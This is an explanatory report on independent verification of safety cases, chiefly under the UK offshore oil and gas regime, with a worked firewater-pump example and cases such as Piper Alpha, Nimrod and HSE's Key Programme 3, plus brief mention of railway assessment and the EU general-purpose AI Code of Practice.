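# Independent checking of safety arguments in offshore oil and gas, on railways and under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

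## Who checks a safety argument, and what counts as checking it

Companies that run oil platforms, railways and other systems able to kill many people at once usually have to show that those systems are safe enough to use. A safety argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to that conclusion. A safety case is the document in which an operator sets out the argument and evidence for one system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as covering "a given application in a given environment". This limit matters because equipment that protects one platform may be useless on another where fires can be larger.

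An operator that has paid for a system and wants it running has reason to find its own safety case convincing, so several regimes bring in someone else to check it. In Britain's offshore oil and gas industry, where the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety, the operator or owner of an installation (the duty holder) must keep a verification scheme. Under this scheme, an independent competent person gives assurance that the safety-critical parts are suitable and remain so. On European railways, an assessment body judges how the party proposing a change has managed the risks. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Assessment body* defines such a body as an independent and competent person or organisation, external or internal, that judges from evidence whether a system can meet its safety requirements. The newest of the three regimes is the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose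 AI, published in July 2025. Under the Code, developers of the most capable AI models undertake to let independent external evaluators test those models.

"Independent", "competent", "verify" and "assess" do not mean the same thing in all three settings. One piece of equipment is enough to show the differences.

### A firewater pump as a worked example

One example is the safety argument for a diesel pump that lifts seawater into an oil platform's fire main. The main feeds a deluge system, a network of open nozzles that drenches the process equipment. The hazard is a gas leak that ignites and heats nearby vessels until they burst and feed the fire. According to HSE's *Water deluge systems*, a severe offshore fire may deliver up to 400 kilowatts of heat per square metre, and steel starts to lose strength significantly at roughly 450 to 500°C. The claim is that in such a fire the pump will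 supply enough water, soon enough and for long enough, to keep the vessels intact while people reach shelter.

Nobody can test a claim as loose as that, so the duty holder writes a performance standard. HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016) defines this as a statement, in words or numbers, of how a system, item of equipment, person or procedure must perform. An invented standard for this pump might be that it starts by itself within 30 seconds of a fire signal and delivers 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour at a pressure of 10 bar for two hours. That covers only what engineers call functionality. Two engineers at the consultancy Atkins, Richardson and Bowker, in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, describe four further headings in common use offshore:

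- availability, the proportion of time for which the pump must be ready
- reliability, how likely it is to work when someone needs it
- survivability, how well it will work after an explosion or fire has hit it
- interaction, the other safety-critical parts on which it depends

For the test evidence, suppose that technicians start the pump every week and measure its output once a year. Over the year, the pump starts all 52 times, and its measured flow is 1,040 cubic metres an hour at 10.3 bar. The operator concludes that the pump meets its standard, that the claim therefore holds, and that the platform is adequately protected against this fire.

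The weak step is from the standard to the claim. Flow measured at the pump does not establish that water comes out of the nozzles. *Offshore Deluge Systems* (2025), a bulletin from the industry body Step Change in Safety, describes platforms where deluge tests gave inconsistent results. Investigators traced this to several components between the pump's seawater intake and the nozzles, with loose corrosion scale a main cause and, in one case, marine growth inside the pipes. Fifty-two automatic starts are also weak evidence if the crew sometimes switches the automatic start off. That happened on Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform where 167 people died in July 1988. The diesel fire pumps were in manual mode because divers were in the water (Scott and Bunn, *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, 2018), and nobody could reach them after the explosion. Water might have achieved little anyway, because the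 distribution pipes were badly corroded and the operator had known of blocked sprinkler heads since 1984.

### Four kinds of check

The narrowest check is to test the equipment. Usually the operator's own technicians start the pump, read the gauges and compare the readings with the standard. A hired outsider may inspect the pump, witness the test or go through the records afterwards. Richardson and Bowker count all of these as verification, but reading the records is weaker than witnessing the test because it depends on the technician having written down the right figures. Even a careful test can only show that the pump meets its standard, and Richardson and Bowker point out that the operational standard for a pump in service takes the design requirements as correct. If the designers assumed too small a fire, the pump can pass every test and still deliver too little water.

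A process inspection examines how the operator arrived at its argument. For fires, HSE lays down a sequence: identify the hazards, estimate their likelihood and consequences, choose protective measures, and set performance standards for them. An inspector can confirm that competent people took each step, justified their assumptions, and reviewed the assessment when the platform changed. The inspector can do this without judging whether 1,000 cubic metres an hour is enough. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) likewise separated independent checks on how a team develops software from independent checks on what the team produces.

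Process inspection lets one inspector cover many safety cases, and an operator that skips steps has probably missed hazards too. But it is easy to mistake for a check of the safety argument itself. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the English judge Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process and not at substance. He found the same complaint in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector, Major Holden, testified that auditors chased paper trails and that the vital question, whether the safety case itself was adequate, "is seldom asked". Holden suggested that the auditors may have lacked the skill, or may have believed that checking compliance with the accepted safety case was the whole job.

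Judging the whole argument means asking the question Holden found missing. For the pump, the checker has to consider whether a gas fire is the right event to plan for, how hot it would burn, whether the specified flow would control it, whether the pump would survive the explosion that started it, and whether a weekly start in calm conditions resembles an emergency. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* makes a related distinction for software between verification ("Are we building the product right?") and validation ("Are we building the right product?"). Someone judging the pump's safety argument needs an answer to both questions, so the offshore term "verification" should not be taken in NASA's narrow sense.

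Potter and Holroyd (2017), in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification*, say a checker should look for a "line of sight" from the events that could start an accident, through the safety case and the performance standards, to the tests that the operator and the verifier carry out. Without it, a checker cannot tell whether the list of critical parts is complete. Their example is Interocean 2, a mobile drilling rig that sank during a move at around the time of Piper Alpha. The assessment of whether the rig would stay afloat after damage used generic criteria for a collision with a ship. In the accident, the towline was lost, and cargo shifted on deck and sheared off the vents to a very large central space. More careful testing against the collision criteria would not have revealed that danger.

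This kind of judgement also takes different skills from writing the case. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned that a safety case needs people who can challenge its assumptions as well as people who can build it, and that the skills to challenge it are too often missing.

Then somebody has to decide whether operation may go ahead. This takes authority more than deeper scrutiny. A manager may rely entirely on other people's judgement of the argument, or may reasonably keep a platform running with a broken pump because a second pump and other barriers are enough. The decision usually has two levels. The operator decides day to day, and if it finds a critical part impaired, it must work out what protection remains and in some cases shut the installation down. The regulator has authority over the operator. Potter and Holroyd explain that, since Piper Alpha, British law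 has barred an installation from operating without a safety case that the regulator has accepted.

A case from 2024 shows why testing and deciding need separate names. On Fulmar A, a North Sea platform run by Repsol, the performance standard for the deluge system required that corrosion and marine growth block fewer than 5% of the nozzles. Three sections of the system failed to meet the standard. Energy Voice reported that Repsol nevertheless imported gas to the platform between 7 and 23 February before shutting down for ten days. *HSE reprimands Repsol for importing gas*, from the same outlet, reports that the shutdown was for a full wet test, flushing and cleaning, and that HSE served two improvement notices. One concerned the state of the pipework and nozzles, and the other concerned Repsol's decision to import gas while the system fell short of the standard.

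The operator's staff, a hired outsider, an accredited body and the regulator could each test the pump, inspect the process or judge the argument. An accredited body is an assessor that a national accreditation body has examined and found to meet a published standard of competence and independence. An operator that hires an unaccredited outsider has to check the outsider's competence and independence itself. Normally only the operator and the regulator can order the platform to stop, though the law may give that power to someone else.

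### Independence and competence

Independence, according to the National Academies, is the most misunderstood feature of independent checking. They describe it as freedom to work without interference or restraint. NASA, following a definition from the engineering body IEEE, divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. In plainer terms there are three ways in which a checker can be tied to the thing under examination:

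- Payment. A firm that lives on the operator's contracts may hesitate to fail the operator's pump.
- Management. An inspector who reports to the production manager has a superior who loses money when the platform stops.
- Earlier involvement. An engineer who calculated the size of the pump is poorly placed to notice that the calculation rests on the wrong fire.

A checker can have some of these three ties without the others, so knowing only that a checker is "external" is little help in judging its independence. An inspector on the operator's payroll may report to a separate safety department and have had no part in the design, and so have only one of the three ties. An outside consultancy that sized the pump and now returns to verify it is outside the operator's hierarchy but is checking its own work.

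In the British regulations that HSE cites, competence means sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities. It applies to both people and organisations. Potter and Holroyd insist that verifiers be competent individually, since hiring a firm does not ensure that the right engineer examines the pump. One good engineer is not enough either, because judging the pump takes knowledge of diesel engines, corrosion, fire behaviour and control software, which few people combine. HSE's *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012) therefore advises operators to confirm that the verifier's team has depth and a spread of disciplines, and that it stays competent.

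An engineer who checks a pump that he sized himself is competent but not independent. A well-documented military case shows the opposite failing, a checker who is independent but not competent. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had drawn up most of the aircraft's safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as "independent advisor". BAE left 40% of the hazards open, including the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft, and did not tell its customer how many were open. QinetiQ had every reason to find out, but it sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports, according to the review's summary, reproduced as *Haddon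 Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

QinetiQ presumably employed people who could have recognised the danger of fuel next to a hot pipe. If so, the organisation had the competence, but the people it assigned to the job did not apply it. QinetiQ's independence from BAE made no difference because nobody made use of that independence.

### Questions for comparing the regimes

We can use five questions to compare safety checking for oil platforms, railways and AI models. Does the checker examine the equipment, the process, the whole argument or some part of these? Who does the checking? Who chooses and pays the checker? What access does the checker have? What effect does a finding have?

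The party that pays a verifier need not be the only one that chooses it. Before Piper Alpha, the British government appointed six bodies to certify offshore installations, and each operator picked one of the six and paid it. What verifiers can check depends on their access. A verifier who receives just a fire pump's test certificate can check only the arithmetic. One who also receives the fire calculations can question the assumptions, and one who also visits the installation can see whether the pump is in automatic mode. Verifiers also need enough time offshore, so HSE recommends that operators include the verifier's work there in their own maintenance plans.

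A finding can lead to anything from a note in a file to a shutdown, and even a correct finding can have no effect. In 1983, five years before the Piper Alpha disaster, a fire protection audit of the platform recommended that the crew stop putting the fire pumps into manual mode when divers were in the water. Scott and Bunn record that the pumps were in manual mode on the night of the explosion.

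## The verification scheme for offshore installations in Britain

Certification of offshore installations began in Britain in 1971, after the loss of the Sea Gem, a rig prospecting for gas in the southern North Sea. The law had required "oil field good practice" since the 1930s, and certification was meant to strengthen that requirement. Potter and Holroyd explain that the government modelled certification on ship classification, in which surveyors inspect a vessel and vouch for its condition. The Department of Energy, then the offshore regulator, appointed and audited the six certifying authorities. In theory, an operator could propose a seventh if it convinced the Department that the new authority had the necessary skills.

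The certifying authorities soon needed guidance on what to certify against. Too many North Sea structures were failing from fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, because designers had used an approach from the Gulf of Mexico without giving enough thought to how the two seas differ. The worst case was the Alexander Kielland, a floating installation that lost a critical structural member in 1980, listed almost at once and turned over about 20 minutes later. The Department issued guidance written with operators, designers and the certifying authorities, and the authorities had to consider it when they judged an installation. Serious problems still occurred. One floating installation was operating without the leak detection that would reveal a crack running all the way through a critical member. Its designers had advised the operator about leak detection, but the operator had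 not understood why it mattered.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, reported in 1990. Operators then had to submit a safety case for every installation. Cullen recommended that certification run alongside the safety cases at first, and that the regulator then consider whether to keep it. After consulting the industry, the regulator replaced certification with verification. Each installation would have its own set of barriers against major accidents, and the duty holder would appoint a verifier to audit them.

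The change made the duty holder, instead of the regulator, responsible for the checker's competence. It had much less effect on who did the checking. In 2017 Potter and Holroyd counted four main verifiers of operating installations, all former certifying authorities. Mergers and market forces had reduced the number from six.

### Macondo and the European directive

In 2010 an explosion and fire at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The trade body Oil and Gas UK told Parliament that verification made such an accident less likely in British waters. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the European Union adopted the same idea in Directive 2013/30/EU, on the safety of offshore oil and gas operations, which requires independent verification of the equipment that guards against major accidents on every installation in European waters. As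 Potter and Holroyd summarise it, the duty holder must ensure that its verifiers are competent and have enough authority to do their job.

Much of this was already law in Britain. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* list what a verification scheme must provide for, and the list in force today is nearly identical. Potter and Holroyd single out one European addition, a "governance statement" that the duty holder makes in the safety case after considering the verifier's comments.

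Britain implemented the Directive through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) (the 2015 Regulations), which came into force on 19 July 2015 and remained in force after Britain left the EU. HSE's guidance for duty holders is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), series number L154. The 2015 Regulations apply in the territorial sea around Great Britain and on the UK continental shelf, while the 2005 Regulations still govern oil and gas work in internal waters such as estuaries. Since 6 April 2026, the 2015 Regulations have also covered offshore installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen, so these need verification schemes too.

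### The list and the written scheme

A duty holder first lists its safety and environmental critical elements. These are the parts of the installation and its plant, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purposes include preventing a major accident or limiting its effect. A major accident includes any fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures someone, or has a significant potential to do so. It also includes major structural damage with the same potential, certain diving failures, and major environmental incidents that result from such events. For most of these purposes, the duty holder must treat a platform that normally has no crew as though people were aboard.

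The firewater pump in the worked example belongs on the list of critical elements because its purpose is to limit the effect of a fire. The software that starts it belongs there too. If the duty holder left the pump off the list, the scheme would probably still have to cover it as "specified plant", a second category that includes equipment for detecting and fighting fires that is not already listed.

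The duty holder must then invite the verifier to comment on the list and must note any reservation the verifier expresses. For example, if the list names the pump and its diesel engine but omits the distribution pipes and nozzles, a competent verifier should object. The duty holder must record the objection, but Regulation 9 of the 2015 Regulations does not require the duty holder to agree with it.

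For a production installation, all of this has to happen before the design is complete. The pump is still only a drawing at that stage, so choosing a larger one adds little to the cost. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must do it before the rig moves into British external waters to operate there.

The scheme itself must be in writing, and either the verifier draws it up or the duty holder does so in consultation with the verifier. Again the duty holder notes any reservations. Schedule 4 to the 2015 Regulations sets out what the scheme has to provide for:

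- the principles for selecting a verifier and for keeping the scheme under review
- how the verifier will get the information it needs
- the nature and frequency of examination and testing
- records of the tests, the findings, the remedial action that the verifier recommended and the action that the duty holder took
- how those matters will reach an appropriate level of the duty holder's management
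- how the duty holder will review and revise the scheme

That list contains no numbers. The duty holder and the verifier decide between them whether the verifier watches the pump run once a year or once in five years. This suits a regime in which one platform may differ greatly from the next, but a scheme can satisfy every heading in Schedule 4 and still require little checking.

### Examination and testing

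Regulation 9 requires the scheme to ensure that critical elements are "suitable" and "remain in good repair and condition", but it does not mention performance standards. That link comes from HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable'*, which treats an element as suitable if it meets its specified standard. HSE wrote the guidance for the 2005 Regulations, but the wording it interprets has hardly changed.

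HSE tells its inspectors that verification must cover more than maintenance once a platform is running, because a well-maintained pump can still be the wrong design. Some duty holders had assumed that maintenance was enough. The scheme must first establish whether each element is suitable, and must provide for reassessment as knowledge, technology and standards change. HSE also expects a scheme to find errors in the choice of performance standards. A verifier who follows this guidance may therefore ask whether 1,000 cubic metres an hour is enough for the fire in question, as well as whether the pump delivers it. Verification then goes some way beyond testing equipment and examines the safety argument, though only for one element at a time.

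Under Regulation 9, the verifier examines the elements themselves, with testing "where appropriate"; documents about them, such as designs, specifications and certificates; and work in progress. For the pump, the verifier could read the fire calculations and the manufacturer's test certificates during design, visit the yard during installation, and witness a full-flow test before the first oil arrives.

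Once the platform is operating, the duty holder is responsible for starting the pump each week and measuring its flow each year. The industry calls such work assurance, and according to Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018), the ICP checks it. The ICP might read the technicians' records, watch one of the tests, and check whether the crew had left the pump in automatic mode.

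The verifier does not have to examine everything, and HSE calls the question of how much evidence to examine the biggest problem in any scheme. For initial suitability, HSE says the verifier should decide how much it needs to see before it can trust the duty holder's process to produce "a relatively error free element", and expects it to examine more where there is doubt. Even an examination of hardware is therefore partly an inspection of process, because the verifier checks a sample of the evidence on a pump, for example, and infers that the duty holder's engineers probably got the rest right.

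The verifier then reports on what it examined, what it found and what remedial action it recommends. The duty holder must take "appropriate action" and record it. If the duty holder is not keeping to the scheme's standards, the verifier must also report that to the duty holder.

The duty holder must arrange for information to pass to and from the verifier and give the verifier "suitable authority" to work effectively. It must also refer material changes in the safety case to the verifier for further comment. For example, the operator might add a gas compressor ten years later beside the vessels that the deluge system protects. A leak there could feed a larger fire than the designers assumed, but the pump would still pass its old test. Referring the change lets the verifier say that the standard the pump is tested against is out of date. The duty holder must tell the regulator the outcome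 of the referral if asked.

The scheme lasts as long as the installation does. The duty holder must review it "as often as may be appropriate" and consult the verifier on any revision. It must also keep the scheme, the verifier's reports, the notes of reservations and the notes of action taken until six months after the relevant version of the scheme is no longer current. It must hold these records at an address in Great Britain that the regulator knows. An inspector can therefore compare what the verifier wrote with what the duty holder did about it.

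### Who may act as the verifier

An ICP, or "verifier", may be one person or a firm. In either case it has to be both independent and competent, and a firm also needs enough suitably qualified, experienced and independent staff. Regulation 2(7) of the 2015 Regulations contains the test of independence, which has two conditions. A person is independent only if both hold:

1. The person's function will not involve considering any aspect of something liable to examination for which that person "bears or has borne responsibility", or where the person's "objectivity may be compromised".
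2. The person is "sufficiently independent of a management system" that has, or has had, any responsibility for any aspect of what the person may examine, "so as to ensure objectivity" in carrying out the work.

The engineer who sized the pump fails the first condition, even if the work was done long ago and the engineer now has a different employer. An inspector who reports to the production manager fails the second. Neither condition covers payment, so a verifier is not disqualified just because the duty holder pays it. A verifier whose dependence on a client's fees affects its judgement could be disqualified only under the general wording about objectivity.

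The test does not require the verifier to work for another company, but an in-house checker may have difficulty meeting the second condition. The 2015 Regulations define a management system as the organisation and arrangements that a person sets up for managing an undertaking, and an employee of the duty holder is part of that organisation. However, regulation 16 requires audits of the management system by someone "sufficiently independent of the system", who may be an employee of the duty holder. The drafters evidently thought that an employee could be independent enough for that purpose. They did not repeat the permission for verifiers or exclude employees from that role.

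The better reading is that an in-house verifier is lawful if it has had no involvement with the equipment and its line of management is separate enough to protect its objectivity. This separation would be hard to arrange in a small company, and Potter and Holroyd describe verification simply as third-party auditing. In-house verification also has a legal disadvantage, because a duty holder prosecuted over its verification scheme has a defence only if it took all reasonable precautions and someone other than an employee was at fault.

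HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a further set of instructions to inspectors, applies a similar approach to firms that sell several services. One person may not both examine an element and carry out the repairs that the examination shows to be necessary, but one company may do both if it has robust management systems to keep the examination objective.

The law requires the verifier to have "such reasonable technical competence as is sufficient" for the functions it performs, and makes the duty holder responsible for ensuring this. The duty holder sets the principles for selecting the verifier, describes the selection criteria in the safety case, and must ensure that the verifier assigns tasks to people qualified to do them. The 2015 Regulations do not require accreditation, and no official list of approved verifiers has replaced the six certifying authorities.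 A regulator that doubts a verifier's competence raises the matter with the duty holder.

### The separate scheme for wells

Wells are subject to similar checks, with the same test of independence and competence. The well operator sets up a well examination scheme before it adopts a design, and an independent well examiner considers the well (or a similar one), the geology, the design and the work in progress. The scheme aims to ensure that, so far as is reasonably practicable, no fluid can escape unplanned, and that the risks to people are as low as is reasonably practicable. It therefore covers the safety of the whole well, which is broader than the suitability of listed equipment. The examiner's opinion can also reach the regulator. The well operator must notify the regulator before drilling, normally at least 21 days ahead, and state that it has considered the examiner's reports and that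 the well's design and barriers suit all the conditions it anticipates. If the plans later change materially, the operator must consult the examiner and send the regulator the examiner's report. The operator may not start if the regulator objects. The well scheme is weaker in one respect, because the well operator has no duty to invite comments on a list of critical parts or to note reservations about the scheme.

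### The regulator's assessment of the safety case

The competent authority under the 2015 Regulations, not the verifier, decides whether a platform may operate. For oil and gas, the authority is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, and for carbon storage and hydrogen it is HSE alone. The operator of a new production platform first sends the authority a design notification, early enough to take account of its comments. The operator then sends the safety case at least six months before operation begins, and may not operate until the authority has accepted it. For a mobile rig, the period is three months.

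The safety case has to show that the duty holder has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has assessed the likelihood and consequences, and has taken or will take suitable measures. It must also show that the management system is adequate. The pump is a small part of this argument. An assessor reading the case can ask whether a jet of burning gas is the right fire to plan for and whether a deluge system is the right response to it, whereas the verifier starts with the pump and its standard.

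HSE tells its inspectors that accepting a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". To demonstrate something in a safety case means to show it rather than prove it, and inspectors should use their professional judgement rather than scrutinise extensively. They should find a demonstration deficient if, for example, weaknesses in identifying hazards would probably invalidate the decisions that follow, or if the duty holder could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. Assessors work from the document and the duty holder's clarifications, and "no verification is involved". For that reason, HSE regards an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious contravention.

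The regulator assesses the argument mainly on paper, while the verifier examines a sample of the equipment and records on which the argument relies. The governance statement, which the duty holder must send with the safety case, is meant to connect the two. In it, the duty holder states that its list of critical elements and their maintenance scheme are or will be suitable, and it must consider the verifier's reports and reservations first. The verifier does not sign the statement, and the duty to include it does not oblige the duty holder to attach the reservations. A regulator that wants to know exactly what the verifier thought of a particular pump may therefore have to ask for the records.

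After the regulator accepts a safety case, the duty holder must review it thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results. Material changes need fresh acceptance. The regulator can also direct the duty holder to revise the case. If the regulator does not accept the revisions, it may suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. Separately, if the regulator concludes that the measures in a safety case against major accidents are insufficient and notifies the duty holder, operating the installation is unlawful until the regulator changes that conclusion.

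### When the verifier objects

In the 2015 Regulations, a reservation is an objection to the list of critical elements or to the content of the scheme. A fault the verifier finds during an examination goes into a report instead. Potter and Holroyd mention a "letter of reservation", which a verifier may issue to a duty holder.

In the added compressor example, the verifier might object that the scheme still tests the pump against a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour when the larger fire needs 1,400. (The fire and the figures are invented.) The objection does not stop production. The duty holder must record the objection, and must have considered it before sending any later safety case with a new statement of suitability. If the verifier repeats the point in an examination report, the duty holder must take appropriate action and record it. It might fit a second pump, or limit the amount of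 gas in the area until it can. It might also commission its own calculation and conclude that the verifier is wrong.

The regulator may not hear of the disagreement at once. Potter and Holroyd note that duty holders must notify the regulator when a barrier fails in a way that needs immediate action, whereas the industry reports verifiers' findings voluntarily. They suggest that an objection could also reach the regulator because a letter of reservation might itself count as a significant change to the case for safety, which would require the duty holder to resubmit the safety case. The 2015 Regulations do not list such a letter among the changes that are always material, so this is uncertain. If the compressor significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must also take measures to reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, whatever the verifier thinks. It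 must suspend the activity if necessary and tell the regulator within 24 hours of adopting the measures.

An inspector who learns of the dispute has more power than the verifier. HSE expects its inspectors to act on significant deficiencies in verification, such as critical elements missing from the list, unsuitable elements, schemes that exist only on paper, and verifiers who lack competence or independence. In all these cases, HSE enforces against the duty holder. It says the verifier "has no duties" under the safety case regulations. Inspectors may look at a verifier's work, but they do so as part of inspecting the duty holder's arrangements.

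There is still one way a verifier can end up in court. If a verifier neglects to examine the pump, prosecutors may charge the duty holder with failing to put its scheme into effect. The duty holder can defend itself by proving that the offence was due to the verifier's default and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. It normally has to give the prosecutor advance notice identifying the verifier. If the defence succeeds, regulation 14 still allows the verifier to be convicted of the offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

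## What inspections found about offshore verification

British offshore operators cut their workforces and maintenance in the 1990s, when oil prices were low. Two people died in 2002 as a direct result of equipment in poor condition, and by 2004 many installations had reached or passed the end of their design lives. HSE responded with Key Programme 3, a three-year inspection programme on asset integrity, which in practice meant how well duty holders maintained their critical elements. Verification had been a legal requirement since 1996, so any widespread decay had developed while verifiers were at work.

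### Key Programme 3

Powell (2008), then head of HSE's Offshore Division, summarised the inspection results in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors visited nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 duty holders. The trade news site Offshore Technology put that at 40% of the platforms in British waters.

Inspectors worked from standard templates, some for the duty holder's offices and some for the installation. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, a team of two specialists and one regulatory inspector gave each topic a colour. Red meant a major failing, amber an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green compliance. White meant the team had not tested the topic or had no evidence. A committee later chose one overall colour for each topic on each platform. Powell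 explains that HSE sent the duty holder a letter for an amber rating and considered enforcement for a red one.

Offshore Technology reported that nearly 60% of the installations fell short on the physical state of the plant. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. The main structures and most of the equipment that contains oil and gas were in reasonable condition, apart from ancillary parts such as valves. Among the critical elements, the greatest concerns were deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuge, the protected area where people shelter from a fire. Powell noted that all of these had been issues at the time of Piper Alpha.

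The inspectors' criticisms of performance standards bear more directly on verification. Many standards were generic, and some companies used the same one on all their installations although the equipment differed. Often a standard had no pass mark, such as a maximum time for a valve to close, so managers onshore could not tell whether the element met it. A verifier has the same difficulty if, for example, the standard for the firewater pump requires only that it supply adequate water, because there is no minimum flow to test against. Duty holders also did too little "full loop" testing, which for the pump would cover everything from the fire signal to the water leaving the nozzles.

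Powell says little about what duty holders did with verifiers' findings and gives no figure for those left open. Powell does report that companies needed to "work better with Verifiers" and use their knowledge to improve, and that many had designed their audits only to check compliance with procedures. Richardson and Bowker report a harsher conclusion from the same review, that verification "was not delivering the benefits expected by stakeholders".

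Verifiers may have overlooked the decay, or they may have reported it to duty holders who did too little. The first would call for better verifiers and the second for more pressure on duty holders. *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators* (Lauder, 2012), written by a policy manager at the trade body Oil and Gas UK, called the programme "something of a wake-up call" that revealed shortcomings nobody had detected. This suggests the first explanation, but a trade body has some reason to describe problems as undetected rather than ignored, and the published results do not show which explanation is right.

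The ten mobile drilling rigs in the programme did better than fixed platforms on most topics. Powell suggested several possible reasons, including regular ship classification surveys and extensive audits by the oil companies that hire the rigs. Rigs are also simpler and smaller, and owners who may want to sell them have a reason to keep them in good repair. But the rigs did no better than the platforms on the maintenance of critical elements, where verification is supposed to matter most, so the extra outside checks had no visible benefit there.

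### How the industry handled findings afterwards

From 2007 to 2010, HSE ran a series of inspections of verification. It published the lessons in its 2012 information sheet as examples of good practice, without saying how many duty holders fell short. Much of the advice concerns how duty holders should handle findings. HSE wanted them to set a deadline for each remedial action, investigate the root causes of significant failures, and have a clear route to senior management for findings that nobody could resolve. It also wanted the verifier to review how the duty holder had identified its critical elements and the resulting list.

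Step Change in Safety published its guide to assurance and verification in response to Key Programme 3. Three years later, Richardson and Bowker still found operators that had kept using design standards unchanged during operation, in at least one case for several years. On some installations, verification and the performance standards were "totally separate activities", so a verifier could complete every task in the scheme without checking whether an element met its standard. Richardson and Bowker do not say how common these problems were, and their firm helps operators write these documents, which gives it a commercial interest in finding fault with them.

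Lauder reports that in 2009 the industry began to count verifiers' findings as an indicator of how well it was controlling major hazards. Participation was voluntary, but 21 companies with more than 200 installations took part. Verifiers grade findings from 1 to 3 and send the duty holder a letter of reservation or concern after a Level 3 finding. They made 35 Level 3 findings across all participating installations in the first quarter of 2009 and seven in the last quarter of 2011. Level 2 findings fell much less, from ten per installation per quarter to nine.

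Fewer examinations probably don't explain the drop in Level 3 findings. The steepest fall came during 2010, from 30 findings in the first quarter to ten in the last, and verifiers completed 96% of their planned work that year, the highest share in the four years that Lauder reports. Equipment may have improved, or verifiers may have become more reluctant to use the top grade. By the end of 2011 they were making well over 1,500 Level 2 findings a quarter and seven at Level 3. The counts alone cannot show whether that difference reflects how serious the defects were or a reluctance to write formal letters to clients.

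### The 2017 inspection pilot

All these counts depend on what verifiers checked. A team from HSE investigated whether verifiers were checking the right things, and Potter and Holroyd describe the method in their 2017 paper.

HSE brought together specialists from several disciplines, with an experienced inspector as facilitator. For each installation, they read the safety case, the performance standards, the written verification scheme and the verifier's inspection reports. They looked for events particular to that installation that would have severe consequences and where the reasoning in the documents seemed to have a gap. They paid special attention to gaps between two disciplines and to unusual changes that might have introduced new risks.

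The specialists typically met twice. At the first meeting they compared findings, because a structural engineer and a fire engineer may each see only part of a problem. They then took time to think and gather more information, and at the second meeting they chose two or three issues. After agreeing on these issues with the inspector responsible for the installation, specialists joined that inspector, where appropriate, on visits to the verifier and to the duty holder's onshore offices. The inspection then continued offshore. Inspectors asked open-ended questions so that staff had to explain how a barrier worked and how they knew it was still suitable.

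The team followed each event along the "line of sight" from the hazard to the verifier's work. In the invented case, an operator adds a gas compressor beside vessels protected by the firewater pump. An inspector would first ask whether the safety case covers the larger fire that the compressor could feed. The inspector would then ask whether the list of critical elements includes everything needed to fight that fire, and whether the pump's standard has risen from 1,000 to 1,400 cubic metres an hour. Last, the inspector would ask the verifier which figure it uses. A verifier still testing against 1,000 may be working carefully, but its tests would not show whether the pump can supply enough water for the larger fire.

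Potter and Holroyd concluded that verifiers "do not necessarily always have an up to date" line of sight, and that a verifier without one cannot comment on whether the list of critical elements is complete. The verifier's own work does not reveal omissions. If a fire pump on the list fails, the verifier has a bad test result to report. But if the list omits the valve that isolates the compressor, nobody writes a standard for the valve, the scheme contains no task for it, and every report can be favourable. The verifier can discover the gap only by starting from the accident and working out what would have to stop it. A comparable failure occurred on the Cambrian railway line in Wales in 2017. British law requires the duty holder to invite the verifier's comments on the list, but the invitation is of little use if the verifier knows the list better than the hazards.

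The pilot does not show how common the problem was, because the team picked events that looked badly managed, and Potter and Holroyd do not report how many installations they covered or how many verifiers lacked the line of sight. They write that the method has consistently produced "real dividends" in understanding and risk reduction, but they give no measurements, and they work for the regulator that designed it. Their explanation of why a verifier would miss an incomplete list is convincing even without figures.

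### Two older cases

The paper's two examples of missed hazards both predate the present verification scheme, so neither is a failure by a verifier working under it.

The first is the floating installation that operated under certification without leak detection, which would now be called a critical element. A crack right through a hollow steel member lets in seawater, and leak detection can warn the crew before the member breaks.

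The second is Interocean 2, the rig that sank during a move. The earlier assessment had covered the relevant property, stability, but only for a collision with a ship and not for the kind of accident that occurred. A complete list of critical elements would not have helped unless somebody had also questioned the standard.

### Evidence from verifiers and recent enforcement

*Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers* (Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing numbers, though its inspection data cover 2015 to 2019. Lloyd's Register is one of the main verifiers, and several of the researchers work there. The researchers surveyed 30 verifiers, and all but one said that duty holders had no influence on what they inspected or reported. Verifiers have an obvious motive to say this, and the survey could not check it independently.

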